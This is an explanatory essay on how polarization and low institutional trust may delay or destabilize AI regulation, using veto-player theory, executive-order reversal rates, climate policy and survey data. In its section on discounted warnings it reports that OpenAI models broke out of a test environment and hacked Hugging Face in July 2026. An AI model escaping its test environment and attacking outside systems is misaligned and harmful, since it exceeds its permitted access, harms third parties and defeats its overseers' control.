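# How political polarization and institutional trust affect the governance of advanced AI

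## What polarization, trust and cooperative norms are, and why they might matter for AI

Political polarization is the division of a country's politics into opposed camps. Institutional trust is the belief that a body such as a government, court, newspaper or company will do what it should. Political scientists have studied both for decades, mostly in elections and legislatures. More recently, some writers have asked how they affect the governance of advanced AI, meaning the laws, orders, standards and agreements governments use to try to steer frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

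Some writers think that a country with hostile parties and little trust in its institutions will regulate AI too late, in response to accidents, and with rules that each new government repeals. Others think these effects are small, or that party competition, public demand for protection and the independence of states in a federal system offset them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where a president can issue orders alone and a minority of senators can block most bills, so the findings may not apply to countries such as the United Kingdom or South Korea.

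### Polarization and sorting

Ideological polarization is the distance between the policy positions of opposing parties or their supporters. For legislators, researchers usually estimate it from roll-call votes, which record each member's yes or no. The standard American method, DW-NOMINATE, places members on a line from roughly −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) in the positions that best fit the recorded votes, so members who usually vote together are near each other. Polarization is measured as the gap between the two parties' average positions. In Congress, that gap has widened since the 1970s, and since the mid-2000s the most conservative Democrat in each chamber has been to the left of the most liberal Republican. But the scores reflect only the questions that leaders bring to a vote, and leaders like votes that unite their own party. Frontier AI has had few recorded votes,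 so it barely affects the scores.

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, regardless of how far apart the two sides are on policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other, so someone who gives 75 to her own side and 20 to the other scores 55. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the average partisan's rating of the other party fell from just under 50 in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020. The thermometer probably overstates hostility toward ordinary voters, because many people asked about "Democrats" or "Republicans" picture politicians, whom they like less. The EA Forum's *Political polarization*, a topic page on the main discussion site of the effective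 altruism movement, dates the growth of American partisan hostility from the 1990s and notes that polarization has held steady or declined in some other countries.

Partisan sorting is the process by which views on an issue come to line up with party membership, and it can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans favor licensing AI developers, and some years later 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans do. If the parties are equal in size, the country is still evenly split, but party membership now predicts a person's view. Sorting often follows party cues, the signals from leaders that supporters use to form an opinion on an issue they know little about. Most people know little about AI, so the way views on it line up with party could change quickly.

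### Trust, and what the surveys measure

The oldest American series on trust in government began in 1958. It tracks the share of people who say they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". That share was 73% in 1958. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reported 17% for September 2025, down from 22% a year before.

In the same month Gallup found that 45% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to handle international problems, and 38% to handle domestic ones. The surveys worded their questions differently, and "a fair amount" is an easier answer to choose than "most of the time". It is therefore safer to follow the trend within one survey series than to compare levels across surveys. That trend is downward. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record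 lows in autumn 2026 on both Gallup questions and for trust in each of the three branches of government.

The effect of question wording is even clearer in surveys about news organizations. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 33% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that 62% had at least some trust in information from national news organizations. Gallup sets a high standard by asking about reporting the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The two series agree on direction. Pew's figure fell from 76% in 2016 to 56% in 2025, and Gallup's fell from between 68% and 72% in the 1970s to a low of 28% in 2025 (Gallup, *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*). Gallup's small recovery since then came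 mainly from Republicans, according to *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026).

Americans have little confidence in large technology companies as well as in government. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* found in June 2026 that an average of 27% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence across 14 institutions, one point above the record low of 2023. For large technology companies, the share was 20%, down from 32% in 2020, and the share with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% within a year. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that by November, 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. These polls measure general confidence, while other polls measure trust in government to regulate AI.

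Social trust is the belief that most other people can be relied on. Surveys usually ask whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful". About a third of Americans now choose the trusting answer, down from nearly half in the early 1970s. In Denmark and Norway, well over half do. A related Gallup question measures trust in fellow citizens as voters, which is different from social trust because a person can trust a neighbor in everyday life and still doubt his political judgment. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reported that 51% trusted the American people to make democratic judgments in September 2026, down from 86% in 1976 and the lowest share since the series began in 1974. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (51%) hardly differed.

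Cooperative norms are shared expectations that rivals will keep agreements, share warnings and accept limits that bind both sides. An AI company that tells a competitor about a dangerous flaw is acting on such a norm, and so is a party that keeps its opponents' safety agency after winning an election. No standard survey question measures these expectations, so researchers look at how often members of opposing parties sponsor bills together, whether governments keep to treaties after a change of leadership, and whether firms report incidents when no law requires it. These measures are indirect, because two parties may cooperate either because they expect to trade places in power or because they want the same thing that year, and their conduct looks much the same in both cases.

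### Trust that changes hands

The averages hide a lot of movement, because trust in American institutions now shifts with control of the White House. Three series that span the change of president in January 2025 show this: Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology*, which breaks down responses to a question first asked in 1958; a survey on information from federal agencies by AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC; and Gallup's average for nine institutions.

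| Measure | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Washington always or most of the time (Pew Research Center; liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, with leaners) | May 2024 to September 2025 | 33% to 5% | 7% to 26% |
| At least moderate trust in information from federal agencies (AP-NORC) | 2024 to 2026 | 72% to 41% | 26% to 49% |
| Average confidence in nine institutions (Gallup) | 2024 to 2025 | 31% to 26% | 28% to 37% |

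Republican trust in the executive branch rose by 83 percentage points in one year on Gallup's question, which is faster than a bureaucracy's performance can change. The agency row probably matters most for AI, because a government that warns of a dangerous system needs people to take its technical information seriously, and on these figures a large part of the audience changes its mind when the presidency changes hands. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, which draws on surveys from May 2025 to March 2026, describes trust as divided by economic security and place of residence as well as by party.

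But the pattern has exceptions. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies*, from a survey in autumn 2026, respondents viewed eight of twelve agencies more favorably than unfavorably. The National Weather Service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are both technical agencies that issue warnings, but 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans viewed the Weather Service favorably, compared with 54% and 41% for the CDC. People who distrust "the government" may also think well of those who work in it. Marketplace's *Why trust in the federal government is down in the dumps* (2026) covers a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government, in which 27% trusted the federal government while positive views of civil servants rose by ten points. So people can have little trust in government overall and still view particular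 agencies favorably. An AI regulator might be viewed favorably by most people in both parties, like the Weather Service, or have less support and a wider partisan gap, like the CDC.

The American decline is also less typical than Americans tend to assume. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reviewed twenty years of surveys in more than 140 countries and found that confidence in national governments was about where it had been two decades earlier, while confidence in courts and elections had risen. The United States, Britain and France were exceptions. Across liberal democracies, the median share of people with confidence in their national government rose from 35% in 2012 to 47% in 2025. In autocracies it was 62%, though some respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. The higher figure in autocracies is a reason not to treat trust as good in itself, since a government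 can have the public's confidence without having good rules.

### Polarization as a risk factor

The argument that polarization, trust and cooperative norms affect the risk of catastrophe relies on the concept of a risk factor, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he puts the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about one in ten over the coming century. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes Ord's risk factors as things that may not directly cause an existential catastrophe but raise the probability of one or weaken the ability to respond. The usual example is war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which might push the countries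 involved to build or use weapons capable of destroying it.

The size of a risk factor is a difference between two probabilities. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the level of the factor, here polarization:

contribution of f = P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its lowest achievable level)

If the chance of catastrophe were 10% in the world as it is and 9% in a world with calm politics, polarization would contribute one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and the formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe either probability.

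Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, applied the idea to politics. Kaj Sotala had already proposed "anti-tribalism" as a cause in 2017. In June 2020, a few months after Ord's book, Alfred Dreyfus posted "EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization" on the movement's forum. In July 2024, someone writing as Yelnats T.J. asked whether American instability was the most important risk factor the movement had overlooked, in "Destabilization of the United States: The top X-factor EA neglects?" The forum's topic page now lists several ways polarization could cause harm: malevolent leaders, societal breakdown, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, and limits on research and advocacy in politically sensitive fields, including AI alignment.

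The later essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which David Althaus posted in February 2026, focuses on fanatics rather than divided countries. It describes fanatics as people who are certain they hold the truth, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and are ready to use any means. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to such fanaticism. It also treats political instability as a related cause, since instability makes fanatical ideologies more attractive and fanatics create more instability. The essay includes reducing polarization among its remedies, but rates measures aimed at AI itself, such as information security and control over computing power, as likely to achieve more. It places hyper-partisan activists in a broad middle ground, well short of fanaticism.

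This literature is mainly about war, seizures of power and the entrenchment of bad values. The claim that polarization makes ordinary AI regulation late or unstable is more modest, and one can accept it without accepting the literature's other claims. Causation may also run from AI to polarization. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present-day AI can itself be a risk factor, and they mention extreme polarization among the harms for which technology companies face scrutiny. If AI systems increase polarization, a country could have both worse polarization and worse AI policy without the polarization having caused the worse policy.

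### What would count as poor handling

Since the probability of catastrophe is out of reach, a test has to look at the step before it, the handling of AI by governments. Five failures are concrete enough to check:

- **Rules come late.** A hazard was on the public record, in a developer's test results or a government evaluation, long before any rule on it took effect. Gridlock, the failure to pass rules because those who can block them do not agree, is one cause. Reactive policy, made in response to a particular event with little preparation, is a common result.
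- **Governments reverse rules before they work.** The sign is a policy swing, a large change soon reversed or replaced, before the main duties apply or anyone has data on their effects. Repeal of a rule that has demonstrably failed does not count.
- **Rules ignore technical evidence.** Their content departs from what the government's own technical staff and outside evaluators reported, without a stated reason. This is the hardest failure to establish, because experts on AI disagree so much among themselves.
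- **Rules go unenforced.** The regulator has no staff, inspects nobody and penalizes nobody, although violations are known.
- **Other countries do not believe them.** Foreign governments decline to match a commitment, or hedge against its end, because they expect the next administration to drop it.

A government can fail all five for reasons unrelated to polarization. AI changes quickly, few legislators understand it, and companies lobby, all of which would slow down a united country too. Attributing a failure to polarization or distrust requires a comparison with a less divided country or period, or with another issue on which the same parties cooperate.

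How easily a rule can be reversed depends on its legal form. American policy on frontier AI uses several forms, described here roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. Companies can drop voluntary commitments whenever they like, though doing so does some damage to their reputations. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a new president can revoke them on the first day in office. Agency rules bind companies directly and usually take longer to undo, because the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that hold up in court. (Export controls on AI chips are an exception. The law exempts them from most of that procedure, so an administration can change them almost immediately.) State laws stay in force when the presidency changes hands, and only the state's own lawmakers, a court or federal preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws on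 the same subject) can remove them. Federal statutes are the hardest to reverse. Repeal requires the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Passing a statute has the same requirements, and even then it can lose its effect without repeal if Congress withholds funding or an administration declines to enforce it.

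## The case that partisan conflict makes AI policy stall and then swing

People who expect polarization to damage AI policy usually have this sequence in mind. Committee staff, agency officials, companies and researchers settle the rules for AI among themselves while most voters ignore it. Then an accident, a scandal or a campaign makes voters and politicians give the issue more weight, and party leaders take it up. When one party's leaders back a measure, the other party's leaders gain by opposing it, because they deny their rivals a success and give their own voters a contrast. Supporters adopt their leaders' positions, so legislators who might have compromised now risk angering their own voters, and bills fail. The president issues an executive order instead, and the next president, from the other party, revokes it.

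The support for this sequence is piecemeal and comes from two theories of how governments make policy, some research on executive orders, and the history of American climate policy.

### How an issue leaves the specialists

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated-equilibrium theory in the early 1990s to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) traces the pattern to limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues, and its leaders can attend to only a few at a time. They leave the rest to subsystems, small communities of officials, legislators and interest groups that each handle one issue and mostly make small adjustments. Most large changes happen in what the theory calls macropolitics, where Congress and the president take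 up prominent issues.

A policy monopoly is a subsystem that one interest dominates, and it usually depends on a simple, favorable public image. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. In quiet periods, pressure for change meets resistance that cancels it. Once outsiders become involved, each change encourages the next. Press coverage leads to hearings, which lead to more coverage, so a modest event can have a large effect.

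Baumgartner and colleagues use federal crime policy as one of their examples. Washington had only a small role in it until the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it, and the share of people who called it the country's most important problem then rose together as riots swept American cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to know which of the three increases came first in the causal chain.

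A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about keeping AI safety out of party politics applies this theory to AI. At the time, neither major American party had a clear position on AI safety. The post warns that if the parties took opposite positions, sudden ideological changes would replace small technical ones, and that a party wholly opposed to safety measures would leave little hope of controlling dangerous systems in the long run.

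The post's main example is gun control. Before the 1980s, policymakers and experts mostly treated it as an issue of crime prevention and public safety. In 1977, at a convention later called the "Revolt at Cincinnati", the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and conservation to the right to bear arms. Gun control then became a matter of political identity. Some states later let people carry guns without a permit, while others expanded background checks or passed red-flag laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from people they judge dangerous.

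But the author expects that even a party generally hostile to AI safety would keep some measures, just as many people in both parties still want to stop anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun. The harm from politicization then depends on how many measures safety requires. If a few are enough, such as testing the most capable models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon, both parties might keep them, but a hostile party could do great damage by dropping part of a long list. The author claims no expertise in politicization and doesn't estimate how many measures safety requires.

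The gun example is better evidence that state policies diverge than that they swing back and forth. Texas and California have very different gun laws, but neither replaces its laws every few years. Baumgartner and Jones do not predict reversals either, because they find that a burst of change often creates agencies and rules that outlast public attention. Such a burst also need not involve party conflict, since large majorities of both parties voted for the 1968 crime act. And because major change usually requires macropolitical attention, someone who thinks present AI rules are far too weak has a reason to want specialists to lose control of the issue. The theory can therefore explain a sudden change in AI policy, but not why the next president would reverse it.

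### Why statutes freeze while orders move

The theory of veto players mostly reconciles two claims about polarization, that it causes too little policy change and that it causes too much. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). A new law can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the present law. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that meet this condition the winset of the status quo. This set shrinks as the players' preferences move apart, and when it is empty, nothing can pass.

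For example, suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 10, and current law is at 1. Suppose also that Congress acts as one player, and that Congress and the president each prefer whichever policy is closer to their own ideal.

- If Congress's ideal is 4.5 and the president's is 5.5, both prefer anything between 1 and 8 to the present law, so a strong bill can pass.
- If Congress's ideal is 2 and the president's is 8, Congress will accept only something between 1 and 3. Both want stricter rules than the country has, yet only a weak bill can pass.
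- If the law is already somewhere between 2 and 8, those same two players cannot agree on any change, because a move that pleases one displeases the other.

Adding a third player whose ideal policy lies between those of the other two doesn't make policy harder to change, so the distance between the extremes matters more than the number of players. When one party is in control, the players' preferences are closer together but still differ. Democrats held the House, Senate and presidency in 1993 and 1994, but President Clinton's health plan still failed, although smaller changes were possible afterwards.

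An executive order within the president's legal powers needs the agreement of only one veto player, the president. Congress could overturn it by statute, but the president would probably veto that. In the illustration, a president whose ideal is 8 sets the policy at 8, and a successor from the other party moves it to 2. This swing of 6 equals the distance between the parties, which is also what blocks legislation. Polarization can therefore stall statutes and make executive policy swing at the same time. Tsebelis claims only that a single veto player makes large changes possible. If two successive presidents want the same AI policy, it doesn't change.

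When legislators cannot agree, Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to make policy instead. The Supreme Court ordered school desegregation when Congress had not, and the European Court of Justice advanced European integration while member states could legislate only by unanimity. Presidents, whom he does not list, can also make policy by order. Unlike a president's order, a court's ruling usually survives an election, so policy made outside the legislature does not always swing.

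According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, most researchers take for granted that countries with many veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. If the stall-and-swing account is right, American AI policy could have both weaknesses, with statutes that cannot adapt to new systems and orders that nobody expects to last.

### How often presidents reverse each other

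Some policies clearly alternate with the party in power. Ronald Reagan denied foreign aid to organizations that provide abortions abroad, and presidents have reversed the policy at every change of party since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depends on both its own features and the later political climate. Of the nearly 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to January 2021, about three quarters are still formally in force. A non-ceremonial order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the issuing president's party had also controlled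 Congress. These figures are consistent with the argument that partisan conflict makes policy swing, but the effect is much smaller than it would be if reversal were automatic. They may understate the problem for AI, because they include many routine orders and because a president can ignore an order without revoking it.

Some executive orders have effects that are hard to reverse. Orders that move, release or assign government property or staff were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. President Obama's 2015 order recalled some military equipment from police forces, and officials destroyed much of it. President Trump revoked the order two years later, with almost no practical effect. An order that released information about a dangerous AI capability would also be hard to reverse, since no later president could make the information secret again.

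Presidents also hold back more than the sequence assumes. Thrower told the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, that presidents often limit themselves when the other party controls part of Congress, because an opposing Congress can block their nominees, stall their other plans or cut an agency's funding. Her research on state governors found that they were less likely to act alone where the legislature was well equipped to resist them, according to Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019). A legislature with a small opposing majority could resist better if it was not very polarized. That finding favors the stall-and-swing view, because a divided legislature may fail both to pass an AI law and to discourage an executive from acting without one.

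*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model of interest groups to make a stronger objection. A president's order can strengthen a weak group, which then softens the opposition and makes the policy easier to keep. An order that required independent testing of AI models might leave behind a testing industry whose staff, customers and lobbyists the next president would have to overcome. But an industry would take time to develop, and an order revoked within weeks of the next inauguration may not have created much of one.

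### What swings cost

The harm from alternation is easy to underestimate because the average policy can look sensible. As an illustration, keep the scale from 0 to 10 and suppose that the best strictness is 5. Let the loss in each period be the squared distance from the best policy, so that large errors count for much more than small ones:

loss = (strictness − 5)²

A steady policy of 5 loses nothing, while a policy that alternates between 8 and 2 loses 9 in every period, even though it also averages 5. A steady policy of 7 is too strict in every period but loses only 4. On these assumptions, a country would do better to keep a mildly wrong rule than to alternate between two that are more wrong.

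In this example, the loss comes only from being far from 5, and switching itself adds nothing, so a country that stayed at 2 forever would also lose 9 per period. In practice, switching does harm that the formula leaves out, because companies rebuild their compliance systems and agencies lose trained staff. The result also depends on the best policy lying midway between the parties. If the best strictness were 8, alternation would lose 18 per period on average, but staying at 2 would lose 36. Someone who thinks one party is right about AI should prefer permanent rule by that party, then alternation, then permanent rule by the other.

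Reversal does more obvious harm to rules that take years to pay off. Suppose that a rule costs 10 units to set up and brings a benefit of 30 only if it stays in force long enough, for instance because inspectors need training and researchers need time to develop reliable tests. If each presidential election reverses the rule with probability *p*, and the rule has to survive *n* elections, then:

expected net gain = 30 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ − 10

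A rule issued just after an inauguration has to last through one election if it needs six years to work, two if it needs ten, and three if it needs fourteen. The table uses two reversal probabilities, 50% and 15%. The lower one is closer to the historical rate for ordinary orders when the presidency changes party.

| Elections to survive | Chance of survival (*p* = 50%) | Net gain (*p* = 50%) | Chance of survival (*p* = 15%) | Net gain (*p* = 15%) |
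|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 85% | 15.5 |
| 2 | 25% | −2.5 | 72% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −6.3 | 61% | 8.4 |

At a 50% chance of reversal, a rule that would be well worth having in a stable country is not worth starting if it must survive two elections. Governments would then favor measures that show results within one term, and companies would delay spending on compliance until after the next election. At a 15% chance, all of the rules remain worthwhile. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether major AI rules are as likely to be reversed as a typical executive order or as the foreign-aid policy on abortion.

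### The climate comparison

Those who worry about the politicization of AI often point to climate change. When the issue first drew wide political attention, around 1990, Republicans and Democrats showed similar levels of concern. Since then Democrats have become more concerned and Republicans less, so the average has moved little. By 2021, the average votes of the two parties' House members on climate bills were nearly as far apart as they could be. The public is less divided on the basic facts. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2024* (2024) describes huge majorities of Americans who think that the earth has been warming, that human activity is the cause and that governments should act. The parties' supporters disagree more about how urgent the problem is. (Surveys of local American officials in 2022 and 2023 found something similar for AI, according to *Local US officials' views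 on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), with a wider party gap on policy than on AI's likely effects.)

Climate policy then went through roughly the sequence that people fear for AI. In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, but it failed in the Senate the next year. President Obama turned to executive action, limiting carbon pollution from power plants and raising fuel-economy standards. President Trump undid many of these measures, President Biden began to restore them on his first day in office, and Trump started undoing them again in 2025. American participation in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 international climate accord, followed the same pattern.

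The details of this history fit the argument less well. More than one in six House Democrats voted against Waxman–Markey, which passed only with some Republican votes. In the Senate, its supporters worked as hard to persuade doubtful Democrats as Republicans, and division within the party helped to kill the bill. By 2022 Democrats agreed with one another much more, and they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, without a single Republican vote. They used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Polarization had helped to produce a major law by making one party more cohesive. In 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to end many of the law's tax credits early, so statutes can swing too when one party controls every veto player and needs only a simple majority. Reconciliation covers little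 besides taxes and spending, so Congress could more easily use it to fund AI testing than to require testing.

Critics of the comparison reply that most other countries never divided over climate as the United States did, and that obstacles unrelated to polarization have slowed climate action more. *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) provides a fairly direct test of the first point. It uses surveys from 36 countries, conducted in up to four rounds between 1993 and 2020. One question asked how dangerous climate change is. Three others asked whether people would accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment. For each question, country and year, the study calculates how much party support accounts for the variation in answers. A score of zero means that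 knowing which party someone supports doesn't help predict their answer.

Party division on climate concern stayed low and fairly flat in 22 of the 36 countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Chile and much of Central and Eastern Europe. It rose clearly in the other 14, which were the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and nine Western European countries, among them Germany, France and Sweden. The critics are right about most of the countries in the study, but the United States is not the only exception. Division grew faster in Denmark, Finland and Norway than in Britain. In Australia and New Zealand, as in the United States, party support came to predict climate concern better than it predicted views on the economy.

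Caldwell and colleagues also found that this growth came from existing disagreements aligning more closely with party, not from more disagreement overall. The surveys cannot show whether people changed their views to match their party, as the party-cue account requires, or changed parties to match their views. Earlier American research that Caldwell and colleagues cite offers some support for the role of cues, because it attributes part of the change to campaigns by political elites that cast doubt on climate science. Free-market beliefs could explain much of the trend in the United States, but not in most of the other countries.

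In the English-speaking countries, most of the growing division in climate concern was between supporters of mainstream parties, while in Western Europe outside Britain, green and right-wing populist parties accounted for much of it. This matters for policy swings because mainstream parties take turns running the government, while a green or populist party more often joins a coalition whose other members can block its plans. However, *The politicisation of climate change attitudes in Europe*, which draws on the European Social Survey, found that voters for mainstream conservative parties were also less worried about climate change than their other political views would predict. Still, the swing mechanism probably applies better to countries where two large parties alternate in power than to those where coalitions govern.

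The study is much less help on the critics' other point, that different obstacles mattered more, because it measured voters' opinions, not government action. Caldwell and colleagues expect that division makes lasting reform harder, but they did not test this. A rough look at individual countries suggests that polarization is only one influence among several. Russia is in the flat group and has not been a leader in cutting emissions, while Britain is in the rising group and has cut its emissions to about half their 1990 level. In the United States, the solidly Republican states of Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity in the early 2020s, because they have plentiful wind and sunshine that companies could profit from.

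Cheap wind and solar power have let emissions fall in places where politicians oppose climate policy. AI safety might benefit in the same way if customers insist on reliable systems and companies can make models safer at little cost. If safety is expensive, or slows a company relative to its rivals, companies will have much less reason to pay for it without rules or public money. A government's failure to keep a policy in place for more than one term would then do more damage than it has done in climate policy.

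## The case that low trust in institutions and media weakens AI governance

Most people cannot check whether an AI model is dangerous or whether a safety test works, so they depend on companies, scientists, journalists and officials to tell them. If they distrust those sources, AI policy could suffer even when political parties agree on what to do. Writers who expect this describe four mechanisms. The evidence for them is uneven, and the best of it concerns taxes, health care and war rather than AI.

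### Warnings that people discount

When a company, scientist or newspaper reports a danger, most of the audience cannot check the report, so they judge it by what the source stands to gain. If the source stands to gain money or influence, they discount the warning, and legislators feel no pressure to act. Once the harm occurs, people can see it without trusting anyone. Legislators who did nothing then want to show that they are acting, so they take up whatever proposal is at hand.

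How much an audience should discount a warning depends on what it thinks the source would have done if there were no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 10% and thinks a company would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If she thinks the company would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no danger, its warning raises her estimate to 50%. If she thinks it would issue the same warning 60% of the time when there is no danger, to impress investors or burden its competitors, her estimate rises only to about 14%.

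She isn't being irrational in the second case. Discounting what a source says is a mistake when she misjudges the source's motives or is just as suspicious of people who have nothing to gain. Distrust of the media makes the latter mistake more likely, because most people learn even the results of independent tests through journalists.

In September 2026, four leading American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes how critics attacked the idea within days. Anthropic was about to seek $100 billion in a public share offering, and its warnings about its own product seemed at odds with its promises to shareholders. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) covers similar suspicions. President Trump called talk of risks to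 humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than present ones, such as the use of AI in war.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long written about AI risk, responded in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to the suspicion that AI companies invented the fear of AI to sell products. He cited a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't show that the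 fear is correct, or that the rules they propose wouldn't also help their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made the point about business interests to Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thought many of the safety concerns were genuine, but noted that cheaper rival models threaten the companies that voice them.

People believe some warnings because the speaker gave something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with talks among three senators from both parties attributed the senators' work on an AI safety bill largely to that resignation. In terms of the formula,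 someone who gives something up to make a warning is less likely to make a false one. Distrust of AI companies may therefore shift influence to people who leave them, rather than block all warnings.

Visible harm also brought quick proposals. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 23, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented their push as a response to panic. But a bill that appears soon after an incident may have taken years to prepare, so its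 timing alone doesn't show that it was hasty.

If distrust delays action in this way, the same warning should persuade people less when it comes from a source they distrust, and the difference should shrink after an incident they can see for themselves. Bills should also follow accidents more often than they follow published test results. The timing of bills is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the source of a warning, because the limited attention that Baumgartner and Jones describe would produce bursts of lawmaking after accidents even where trust is high.

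### Sacrifices that people refuse

People who believe a warning may still refuse to make the sacrifices needed to act on it. In *Why Washington Won't Work* (2015), the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph argued that Americans have become polarized mainly in their feelings about the other party, and that the resulting distrust has deadlocked Congress. In an interview with Chamberlain, in *Compromise is a dirty word*, Rudolph described how distrust leads to deadlock. Major laws usually require both sides to give something up. People who distrust the party in power do not believe its promises about a law's future benefits, so they will not make the sacrifice. Their representatives then have no reason to compromise.

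On this view, trust matters most for people whom a policy asks to act against their ideology. As an illustration, suppose a person supports a policy when:

t × b > c + s

Suppose a person supports a policy when *tb* > *c* + *s*, where *b* is the benefit the government promises, *t* is the probability they give to receiving it, *c* is their material loss, and *s* is how much they object to the policy in principle. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, someone with no objection in principle supports the policy when *t* is above 20%, but someone whose objection is worth 4 needs a *t* above 60%. If trust falls from 70% to 30%, only the second person changes their mind. People with such objections often support the party out of power, and they now trust the government least.

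*Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* (Rudolph and Evans, 2005) found that trust mattered more to support for spending among conservatives, who had more to give up. In Rudolph's *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts*, trust raised support for tax cuts only among liberals. Trust therefore helps governments of either party win support from people whose ideology inclines them to oppose a policy.

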